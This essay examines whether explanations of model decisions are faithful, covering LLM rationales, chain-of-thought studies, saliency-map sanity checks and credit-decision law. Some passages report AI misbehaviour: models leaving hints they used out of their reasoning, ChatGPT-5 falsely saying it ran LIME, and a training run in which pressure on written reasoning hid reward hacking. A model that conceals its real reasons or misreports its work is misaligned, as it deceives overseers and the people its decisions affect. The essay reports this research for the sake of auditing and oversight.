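None of these results could have come from a single chain. A single chain can contain a statement about self-preservation, but it can't show what would have happened without that statement. It may lack the word "Wait", but so do many others. A chain that calls a candidate overqualified may be a reasonable reading of the résumé, and the bias appears only if the model makes that remark more often for some names than for others. Suppose it does so in 30% of chains for one name and 36% for another. With 500 chains each, the difference is about twice its standard error, which is barely enough to distinguish it from chance. Greedy decoding would give one chain per name, so repeating the run would not reveal this difference.

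### Consistent rationales can still be wrong

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested three language models at temperature 0. The models had to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed in two shops, and score how much each feature contributed to the decision. The researchers ran every experiment five times, and the average results varied by less than 5%.

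Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Teofili and colleagues asked for the scores directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or with ten worked examples, and compared the resulting feature rankings. ChatGPT-5's rankings were the most consistent, with an average Kendall's tau of about 0.6, meaning two prompts put roughly 80% of feature pairs in the same order. For Claude 4.6 Sonnet and a small Llama model, tau was often between 0 and 0.5. All the prompts asked for the same information, so a lender that fixes one prompt makes its reasons repeatable but doesn't show that they are better than those another prompt would have produced.

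The models' own scores were also less faithful than those of methods that alter the input and query the model again. Teofili and colleagues removed the top-ranked features and measured the area under the curve of the model's performance. A smaller area means that performance fell faster and the scores were more faithful. The area was between 0.15 and 0.32 for the models' own scores of whole fields, but below 0.1 for the methods that queried the model again.

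When the researchers asked the models how they had calculated the scores, ChatGPT-5 usually said it had run LIME, although no model had run such an algorithm. In some other answers, it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described the same rule of thumb in all 20 cases, but its feature scores were less faithful than ChatGPT-5's.

Agreement between rationales still helped identify which features to test. Teofili and colleagues built a program, Ellmer, that alters the input to test only the features that come up most often across the three prompts. Its explanations were nearly as faithful as those from a full search, and it used between a tenth and a hundredth of the tokens.

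Pawar and colleagues also checked their steadier, fixed-name explanations against the models' behaviour by changing one client feature at a time and recording how often the recommended advisor changed. The correlation between a model's ranking of its three features and their measured influence averaged only 0.35. In 58% of responses, at least one feature the model hadn't named had more influence than the least influential one it had named.

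That 58% makes the explanations look worse than they are. Each score came from only three trials, and the comparison uses the highest score among 15 unnamed features, some of which will score high by chance. On average, the three named features changed the recommendation 58% of the time, against 56% for the three highest-scoring unnamed ones. The models named influential features but left out others that mattered about as much.

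### Training for consistency

In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to give explanations that are more consistent across related questions, rather than across repeated runs. An inconsistent model might explain that sparrows can fly because "all birds can fly", and then answer that penguins can't. The researchers had GPT-4 write follow-up questions and Claude 2 answer them in line with the original explanation, then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the results.

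They measured how often the model's answers to follow-up questions matched what a reader would expect from its explanation, using another language model in place of a human reader. The rate rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

Chen and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate property and did not measure it. But if a faithful explanation is one that helps people predict the model, their measure comes close to testing it. They did not measure how well readers would have predicted the model without the explanation, so some of the gain could come from the model becoming more predictable in general.

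The training sometimes made the model's explanation more precise, and sometimes left the explanation the same but changed the model's other answers to fit it. The second kind of change can make the explanation true of the new model, but not of the old one. If a lender trained its model until "refused because of low savings" predicted its decisions well, the explanation might be accurate for next year's applicants and still be wrong about why the old model refused Alice.

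Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained for something closer to faithfulness. They used feature attribution to rank the words in a question by their influence on the answer and by their influence on the explanation, then compared the two rankings. The match varied widely among the five explanations they sampled for each answer. With LIME, the rank correlation on one dataset averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. LIME's random sampling may account for some of that gap, but with a gradient method that needs no random draws, the averages still ranged from 0.34 to 0.49. A lender that fixes the seed gets one of these explanations without knowing how well it matches the answer.

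They then trained a Llama model to prefer the better-matched explanation in each pair, which raised the average correlation from 0.18 to 0.21. Training it to imitate the better explanations instead lowered the correlation to 0.11. The gains were mostly confined to the attribution method used in training, so a model trained with LIME hardly improved when the researchers tested it with gradients. So far, training has brought rationales only slightly closer to one measure of faithfulness, and the gains don't carry over reliably to other measures.

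### The dispute over faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues make the best case for trusting rationales. In the experiments described earlier, rationales reduced other models' prediction errors by 11.0% to 36.5%. The result also held when the researchers used chains of thought instead of explanations meant for users.

A model's own explanations of its answers were consistently more useful for predicting its behaviour than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a rationale contains some information about the particular model that wrote it, not just generally plausible reasons.

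They also found that, on the income-prediction task, a rationale was about 1.4 times as likely to mislead all five predictors if education had changed, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference. So on that task, the failures look more like difficulty describing a complicated judgement than concealment of bias. This may not hold for other tasks, since in the résumé experiment the name affected decisions through remarks that looked innocent.

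Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They set four criteria for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on those steps, and the chain must include every critical cause, though not every internal computation. The reasoning must also be sound, but they apply this criterion less strictly because the model may actually have reasoned badly.

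A language model's explanation can omit or misdescribe how it reached its answer. In a 2023 experiment, researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. This reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the position. In 2025, researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints in only about 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its internal activity combined an approximate lookup with a calculation of the final digit, but its explanation described carrying the one.

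Barez and colleagues think such mismatches may be hard to avoid, because a model processes many things in parallel and may have several routes to the same answer, while a written chain of thought can follow only one at a time. They accept the continued use of chains of thought but want claims based on them to come with separate tests. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain reflected the model's computation.

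Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests with hints confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Like Macar and colleagues, they found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning. They also found that allowing models to generate more text raised the rate of mentioning the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. If more text means more attempts, this result is less reassuring for Alice, who receives only one rationale. A hint that appears in one rationale out of five would appear at least once in ten rationales 89% of the time. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

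The two sides disagree more about what an explanation has to do than about the evidence. A rationale can help an observer predict a model, as Mayne and colleagues found, and still omit an important cause. Whether helping with prediction is enough depends on what the rationale omits. Alice can still use a rationale that correctly names her savings but leaves out her credit history. But if it leaves out that the model treats her name as a warning sign, it would hide the fact she would most want to know.

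People are also poor judges of whether an explanation meets the standard. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to change a text just enough to reverse their own prediction. Larger models succeeded much more often. Models that were asked to identify their key reasons before editing changed more of the words people considered important, but their edits reversed the prediction less often.

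### What randomness does to the tests

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. These tests check whether altering an input changes the answer, but a language model may give a different answer when the input is the same, or because of a missing comma. The paper concludes that a single run cannot be definitive evidence of faithfulness.

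That is a good reason to repeat the test and add controls, but not to abandon it. Suppose a lender deletes the savings figure from an application, and the decision changes in 30 of 100 runs. If the decision also changes in 28 of 100 runs on the unaltered application, the deletion has had almost no detectable effect, and the test provides little evidence that savings mattered. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses this sort of design. When a model rejects a candidate for lacking something, the researchers add the missing fact to the candidate's profile and ask again. They compare the result with what happens when they repeat the original question and when they add an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

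Greedy decoding makes such a test repeatable but less informative. Deleting the savings figure changes the greedy decision if it lowers the probability of refusal from 51% to 49%, but not if it lowers it from 95% to 55%, even though the savings mattered far more in the second case. A tester can detect this difference if they can see the probabilities or estimate them from repeated samples.

### The trace or the distribution

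If the lender drew the decision at random, it might explain either the *trace*, which is the particular chain of thought that led to Alice's refusal, or the distribution of chains and decisions that the model could have produced for her application.

Macar and colleagues favour studying the distribution of reasoning traces. They are right for questions about the model, such as whether it treats people with different names differently, because the answer depends on how often it makes each decision. But Alice's refusal came from one trace, and the other traces show only what the model might have written on another occasion.

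An explanation of why the model refused Alice should therefore start with the trace, and the distribution can be used to test which parts of the trace mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) combines the two by measuring, for each step in a trace, how often the model reaches its original answer when it continues from just before the step and from just after it. Suppose the model refuses Alice in 40 of 100 continuations from just before it writes "the loan is long for her income", and in 85 of 100 from just after. The step raised the probability of refusal by 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Alice learns much more from this than from the sentence alone, though she still doesn't learn what led the model to write it.

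The distribution may also show that chance affected the decision, which no individual rationale shows. If the model would have approved Alice in 45 of 100 runs, part of the true explanation for her rejection is that she was unlucky. A lender can remove the luck by using greedy decoding for the decision or by taking a majority vote of many runs. If it uses a vote, the explanation has to cover the votes, not just one chain of reasoning from the winning side.

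In either case, the lender has to keep the decision and its reasoning together, or the two may contradict each other. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, the researchers drew each agent's action separately from the answer in its text. In the 92,874 decisions where other agents could see the rationales, the action contradicted the rationale 27.2% of the time. For 11.0% of the decisions, the software had the model write a new rationale to match the action, and for 16.2% it gave none. The new rationales were consistent with the decisions but couldn't have caused them, because they were written afterwards.

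## How determinism can hide an unfaithful explanation

An AI system can give the same rationale word for word every time and still leave out what caused its decision. Feature attributions can fail in a similar way, and their hidden error can be calculated. The expected squared error of a single run is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many runs, and variance measures how much single runs scatter around that average. A user who reruns the software with new seeds can see the scatter. Fixing the seed hides it without reducing the expected error in the one explanation Alice receives.

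### An unlucky seed

Suppose the true attributions are 0.30 for Alice's savings and 0.28 for her credit history. The software estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.03. The error in the gap between them then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.03^2}$, or about 0.042, roughly twice the true gap of 0.02. The software will therefore rank credit history first for about 32% of seeds.

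One of those seeds might give 0.27 for savings and 0.31 for credit history, each only one standard deviation from its true value. If the lender has fixed that seed, every run will put the two features in the wrong order. Nothing in the output will look unusual, and an auditor who regenerates the letter will get an exact match.

Trying one new seed wouldn't tell her much, because it would contradict a wrong letter 68% of the time and a correct letter 32% of the time. With five new seeds, there is an 85% chance that at least two give different orders, and with ten the chance is 98%. If that happened, she would know that the order is unreliable, whichever one the letter gave.

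Sixteen times as many samples would cut each standard deviation to a quarter, so only about 3% of seeds would give the wrong order. The lender could then fix the seed with much less risk.

A lender that uses one seed for everybody gives identical applicants identical reasons, but it also gives everybody the same sampling error. Suppose applicants average €10,000 in savings, but the 100 background rows drawn with the shared seed average €11,500. If a linear model gives higher scores for more savings, someone with €10,500 would be told that her savings counted against her, when they slightly helped. All the other letters would contain the same €1,500 error. If the lender drew new background rows for each applicant, the errors would fall in both directions and largely cancel out across many letters.

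If a method uses no random numbers, all of its error is bias, and rerunning it can't reveal that bias. For example, the first-layer version of Kernel SHAP can give a score to a feature the model ignores. The owner of an explanation method can also bias it on purpose, and a rerun will reproduce that bias too.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

Two deterministic methods can contradict each other on every run. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from a neural network used to look for vulnerabilities in source code. For the same function in the same code, plain gradients gave a positive contribution and Integrated Gradients a negative one. Warnecke and colleagues found a similar conflict between LRP and LIME over two variables. The methods measure somewhat different things, so both results may be calculated correctly. But a programmer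 who wants to know whether the function led the network to flag the code can't rely on both.

The best-known evidence that a repeatable explanation can have little to do with the model is Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The researchers made a map for a trained network, replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, and made the map again. With random weights, the network can no longer recognise anything, so a map that reflected what the trained network had learned should change a lot.

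"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods by scrambling a network's layers one after another, starting at the output. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, which calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when no learned weights were left. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model.

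In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

On a photograph of a bird, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the attributions changed, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the input, so the shape of the picture remains visible regardless of what the network has learned. Someone who judged the maps by eye could easily have accepted one from a network with randomized layers.

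### The dispute over the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objected that the choice of images might explain the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network might highlight it too. The two maps can then match even if the method depends on the model.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would look different from the map for an untrained one. In one task, they placed two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, side by side and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. The maps for untrained networks highlighted both photographs. For the trained network, Guided Backprop correctly highlighted only the espresso. They still agree that nobody should use an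 explanation that is independent of the model, but they think the test may be too weak to show which methods are better.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. One is that scrambling only the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, whether or not they are random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. That explains why some maps change little when the network is partly scrambled, but not why Guided Backprop's maps stayed much the same when all the weights were random.

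The other problem is that the test rewards noise. A map scores well if it changes after scrambling, and two maps of random dots differ as much as any. Binder and colleagues compared methods by covering parts of each image with blurred patches and measuring the effect on the prediction. Guided Backprop, which does badly on the scrambling test, clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this measure.

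Their point about noise applies to reproducible methods too. Suppose a program used the model's weights as the seed for a map of random dots. It would draw the same map on every run and a completely different one if someone scrambled the weights. The program would be reproducible and pass the sanity check, but its map would have nothing to do with which parts of the image the model used.

So a method may fail the test and still work on other tasks, or pass it and still be useless. But the test is more informative than a stability score. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) measured both infidelity and max-sensitivity, a stability score that gives the largest change in an explanation after a small change to the input. As the researchers scrambled more layers, infidelity rose sharply but max-sensitivity hardly changed, so the stability score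 alone would not have shown that the explanations were getting worse.

Researchers now apply the same idea to tools for interpreting the internal activity of language models. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites that activity as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally stands for a concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions, whose key parts stayed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. One restricted version could still turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees, so it may have learned something useful. Still, the usual scores barely distinguish a fully trained tool from one that had little freedom to learn.

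Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four designs they tested reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related argument about tools that describe a model's internal activity in English and then rebuild the activity from the description. A successful rebuild shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activity, but the description may not explain what the activity does in the model, just as a barcode identifies a product without describing it.

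### Tests that follow a known trend

He, Chen and colleagues looked for a better test of faithfulness. They gradually changed the model or the input in a known direction and checked whether the explanation changed accordingly. Two of their three tests use a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that researchers train into a model. Here, the rule made the model choose a particular label when a picture had a small white square in the corner.

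The score is the correlation between the trend in the model and the trend in the explanation, so 1 is best. The table gives the examples they use to introduce the tests:

| What the researchers changed | What the explanation should do | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the backdoor into the model step by step | Highlight more of the square as the model learns the rule | Plain gradients, 0.979 | LIME, 0.607 |
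| Added the square to the picture piece by piece | Highlight more of the square as the model responds to it | Integrated Gradients, 0.948 | Plain gradients, −0.880 |
| Trained an ordinary model from scratch | Change less as the model settles down | Plain gradients, 0.814 | Kernel SHAP, 0.286 |

Plain gradients were equally reproducible in all three examples, but their scores ranged from almost perfect to strongly negative. In the second example, the map tended to highlight less of the square as the square's effect on the model grew, and rerunning the method would have produced the same misleading map.

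He, Chen and colleagues also separate faithfulness from robustness, which is stability under small changes to the input rather than reproducibility. On a standard set of small photographs, they found that LIME and Anchor, a method with a formal guarantee of robustness, were both robust but scored relatively low on faithfulness in the trend tests.

In another experiment, the method that used randomness was more faithful. The researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes at the coast and cats in bedrooms. It later identified 90% of the backgrounds correctly without the objects, but only 58% of the objects without the backgrounds, when guessing would have scored 50%. An accurate explanation should therefore have pointed mostly to the background. A variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over randomly altered copies of the picture did, scoring 0.81 for similarity to a map of the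 background. Ordinary Integrated Gradients, which gives the same result every time, highlighted the aeroplane as well as the sky and scored 0.25. The network probably made some use of the aeroplane, so this map wasn't entirely wrong, but it would have made the network's reliance on the background harder to notice.

### Putting pressure on what a model writes

Developers can also hide a problem by training a model's explanations to look better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that directly trained the model's written reasoning. This hid *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut to a good grade without properly doing the task.

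According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61% during the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% is a fair measure of the increase in shortcuts, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

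If a lender tries to stop a model from using an applicant's name by penalising rationales that mention it, the model may learn to leave the name out while still relying on it. The evidence comes from one small run, though, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts it used.

Nobody fixed a seed or switched to greedy decoding to produce this effect, so the case is not evidence against determinism. A model that gave a different rationale on every run could learn the same omission, and greedy decoding would only make a particular omission repeat. But a fixed seed, like pressure on the text, can remove the visible sign of a problem while the problem remains.

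### Why a repeatable error is easier to find

Adebayo and colleagues could judge Guided Backprop clearly partly because it is deterministic. When its map stayed the same after they scrambled the network, they could rule out chance. The test is harder to apply to LIME. In the security study by Warnecke and colleagues, two LIME runs on an unchanged network shared fewer than half of their top features, so a different list after scrambling might be due to chance.

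Fixing the seed can also make a comparison more precise. Suppose an auditor adds €1,000 to Alice's savings to see how the attribution changes. If the model is linear and both runs use the same background rows, the €1,500 error appears in both attributions and cancels out. If each run uses new rows, the random errors could easily be larger than the effect the auditor is looking for.

A shared seed also makes a systematic mistake easier to recognise. If she compares 100 letters with exact Shapley values, she will find the savings figure wrong in the same direction every time and can trace the error to the background data. But determinism helps people find errors only if they compare the explanation with the model. Just rerunning the software and checking that the letters match would not reveal the mistake.

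### Checks that expose a hidden error

An auditor has three fairly cheap checks, and each can miss faults that another would catch:

| Faulty explanation | Trying new seeds | Randomising the model | Changing the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed reverses two close features | Usually exposes it | Misses it | May miss it, because the features matter about equally |
| The program prints "credit history" under every refusal | Misses it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
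| The program uses the model's weights to pick reasons at random | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it |

The lender can keep one official seed for the letter and run the software with, say, ten others before sending it. Each run should also draw new background rows. If the method has no bias, averaging ten runs would cut the chance of putting Alice's savings and credit history in the wrong order from 32% to about 7%.

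A lender can test whether an explanation reflects its credit model by randomly shuffling which borrowers are labelled good or bad payers in the training data, then training the model again. If the explanation software still gives Alice the same three reasons, they probably don't come from what the original model learned. Two lists of three features picked at random from 16 would match only once in 560 times.

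Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies here too. Alice's savings may be so far from the average that almost any model would give them a large attribution. The lender should therefore repeat the test for many applicants. It should also check that the reasons change more after the shuffle than between two ordinary runs, because otherwise a noisy method would pass.

An auditor can test an explanation by writing down what it implies about an altered application before running the model on that application. This test needs a comparison with features chosen at random. When He, Chen and colleagues deleted the 20% of a piece of code that plain gradients ranked highest, the model's score for "vulnerable" fell by 72%. This drop doesn't support the explanation, because deleting a random 20% lowered the score by 88%.

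The researchers suspect the usual problem with deletion tests, which is that removing information creates unnatural inputs. On small photographs, a program for detecting unfamiliar inputs flagged 10% of the original pictures and 64% of those with the important parts removed. The auditor should therefore replace Alice's savings with a realistic figure instead of a blank.

She should also change things the explanation doesn't mention. Google's developers could see that shortcuts were becoming more common because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Similarly, an auditor who suspects the model reacts to Alice's name has to change the name and count the refusals, even if every rationale on file is about her savings.

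## What the law asks of the reasons for a decision

The main American and European rules on refusals call for accurate reasons, and none expressly requires an explanation method to give the same result twice. An American case about public employees comes closest to a right to recompute, but it concerns the score behind a decision, not the explanation.

### What a US lender has to tell an applicant

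In the US, a lender that turns Alice down must send her an *adverse action notice*, which either gives the reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, impose this duty. The statement of reasons must be specific and "indicate the principal reason(s)". It isn't enough to say that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

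The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for consumer lending, gives the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a credit scoring system, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". A notice can therefore fail by naming a factor that the model didn't use or by leaving out a principal reason.

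The lender has to give the actual reason, even when another would sound more plausible. If the age of Alice's car counted against her, the lender must include that in the notice, although she may not see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

Accuracy also takes priority over uniform wording. Many lenders choose reasons from a standard checklist. According to an appendix to Regulation B, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender can't tick the closest factor on the list if it used a different one. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". In the experiment by Pawar and colleagues, language models gave much more consistent reasons when they had to pick from a fixed list. A lender could use such a list only if the list included every factor that might be a principal reason,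 or left room to add one.

In other respects, Regulation B requires less than a full explanation. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The commentary doesn't require the lender to rank the reasons either, so two runs that put the same three features in different orders would support the same notice.

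Order does matter under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that used a credit score in refusing an applicant must disclose, in order of importance, up to four key factors that lowered the score. The limit rises to five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. If two runs swap the first and second factors, at most one of the disclosures is right, unless the factors tie. The CFPB warns that disclosing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

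The reasons also have to come from the stage of the decision that the applicant failed. Suppose a credit model passes Alice, but a loan officer then reads her file and refuses her. Exact Shapley values for the model would be reproducible and faithful to the model, but the commentary requires reasons from the loan officer's review. If a lender refuses everyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as a reason, whatever the model's attributions are.

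The rules are less clear about a language model that decides applications. The Federal Reserve's parallel version of the rule, in the eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, separates statistically validated credit scoring systems from all others, which it calls *judgmental*. For a judgmental system, the CFPB's commentary requires reasons based on what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. A language model that nobody had validated as a scoring system would seem to count as judgmental, even though no person made the decision. The general requirement of accuracy would still apply, so a rationale that left out the main cause of the refusal would probably breach it, even if the model wrote the same rationale every time.

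### Two permitted methods can give different reasons

Under Regulation B, more than one list of reasons can be acceptable for the same decision. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a credit scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

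The two methods can disagree. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard that adds up points for each factor (the figures are invented):

| Factor | Alice's points | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 | 30 | 34 |
| Loan duration | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Credit history | 20 | 32 | 35 |
| Existing credit lines | 15 | 20 | 33 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, Alice is 20 points short on savings, 16 on duration, 12 on credit history and 5 on existing credit lines. Compared with all applicants, she is 28 points short on duration, 24 on savings, 18 on existing credit lines and 15 on credit history. Either method would produce a compliant three-reason notice naming savings and duration, but the third reason would be credit history under the first method and existing credit lines under the second.

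Two lenders with identical scorecards can therefore lawfully give Alice different reasons, but that doesn't entitle either lender to give her whatever reasons its software happens to return. Each permitted method compares her with a definite group of people. The lender can calculate that group's averages once, when it develops the scorecard, and reuse them for every applicant. On an ordinary scorecard, the permitted methods are thus reproducible with no loss of accuracy.

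On a scorecard like this, exact Shapley values are the same differences between Alice's points and an average. They match the first method's results if the background group is people who just passed, and the second method's if it is everyone who applied. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a comparison close to the approval standard, which resembles the first method.

Most modern credit models don't add up separate points for each factor, so neither method applies to them directly. Under the commentary, lenders may also use any other method that "produces results substantially similar to either of these methods". It is unclear how to apply that test when factors interact, because the factors then have no separate scores to compare with an average. A lender could argue that Shapley values with a suitable background are the natural extension. Someone challenging the notice could reply that Shapley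 values divide up the effect of an interaction by a convention that isn't in the commentary.

The words "substantially similar" probably allow for some sampling error. The results are similar in any ordinary sense if using 100 randomly drawn background rows changes an attribution slightly and the same factors stay on the list, but not if the sample changes every reason on the list.

### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance on algorithms

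The CFPB once took the position, in Circular 2022-03, that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It also noted that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders relying on them must be able to validate the approximation. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against using a sample reason from the checklists that didn't reflect the real one.

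Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the CFPB concluded that the documents should not be enforced while it reviewed them, but the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center, a legal advocacy group, observes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that in its withdrawal notice the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents.

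The circulars interpreted Regulation B, and withdrawing them did not change the regulation or its commentary. Lenders must still describe the factors they actually scored. But the agency no longer states explicitly that they must check an approximate explanation before relying on it. The duty of accuracy arguably implies this requirement, because a lender that has never compared its SHAP estimates with the model has little basis for calling them accurate. A lender could now dispute that inference more easily.

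### The teachers who could not recompute their scores

The best-known American case on checking an algorithm's result concerned teachers in Houston. From 2011 to 2015, the school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a statistical program that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the Texas average. The software company SAS owned the program and kept its workings secret, even from the district.

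The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in three successive school years it "exited" 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from taking someone's property, including a protected job, without due process of law.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), agreed that the Houston teachers had a serious claim. Under earlier cases, a public employer must explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher "to show any error that may exist". The Houston teachers couldn't show errors in their scores. The school district admitted that it did not check the scores, and that any teacher who tried to replicate one would fail. The teachers' expert, who had much better access to the underlying code, also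 failed to replicate the scores.

The court compared the case with one from 1982, in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers for using drugs. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. An appeals court held that a general description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a chance to run their own test. The Houston court considered the teachers' position worse in one respect, because drug testing is well established while the value of EVAAS was in dispute.

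The district objected that the Constitution doesn't require that teachers be able to replicate a score to the last decimal point. The court answered that a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. The program divided each teacher's result by its standard error and put anyone below −2 in the lowest of five categories. A teacher at −2.01 would therefore be in the lowest category while one at −1.99 would not, though the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

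Each score also depended on everyone else's. If the district corrected one teacher's data, it would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change the other scores. The court called this a "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that a teacher would need the data behind all the scores to verify her own. Alice couldn't recompute her SHAP attributions from her own file either, because she would also need the background data.

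The court treated a score as accurate as long as SAS's software had calculated it correctly from the right data, using SAS's own method. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching. The Constitution requires only a rational connection between the policy and its purpose, so the court held that a government may use "blunt tools". The case therefore supports a right to check that an official result came from the stated procedure, even if the procedure is poor.

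The ruling has other limits. It let the due-process claim proceed to trial but did not finally decide whether the district had broken the law, and the parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). Due process also binds governments, not private companies, so it would not help Alice against an ordinary bank. And the teachers wanted to recompute the score, the equivalent of Alice's probability of default; none of them had received a list of reasons that changed between runs.

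Deterministic software would not have helped the teachers, because outsiders couldn't run EVAAS even if it gave identical scores on every run inside SAS. The court said that when a public agency bases dismissals on "secret algorithms incompatible with minimum due process", the remedy is to overturn the policy. It did not order the company to reveal its secrets.

### The procedure "actually applied"

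The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained in February 2025 what this information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached its assessment, it sent her a score that showed very good credit and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

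The explanation and the decision therefore contradicted each other. An Austrian court had already found the agency's information inadequate. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice how much the agency must disclose. The enforcing court's expert had recommended disclosing CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the answer.

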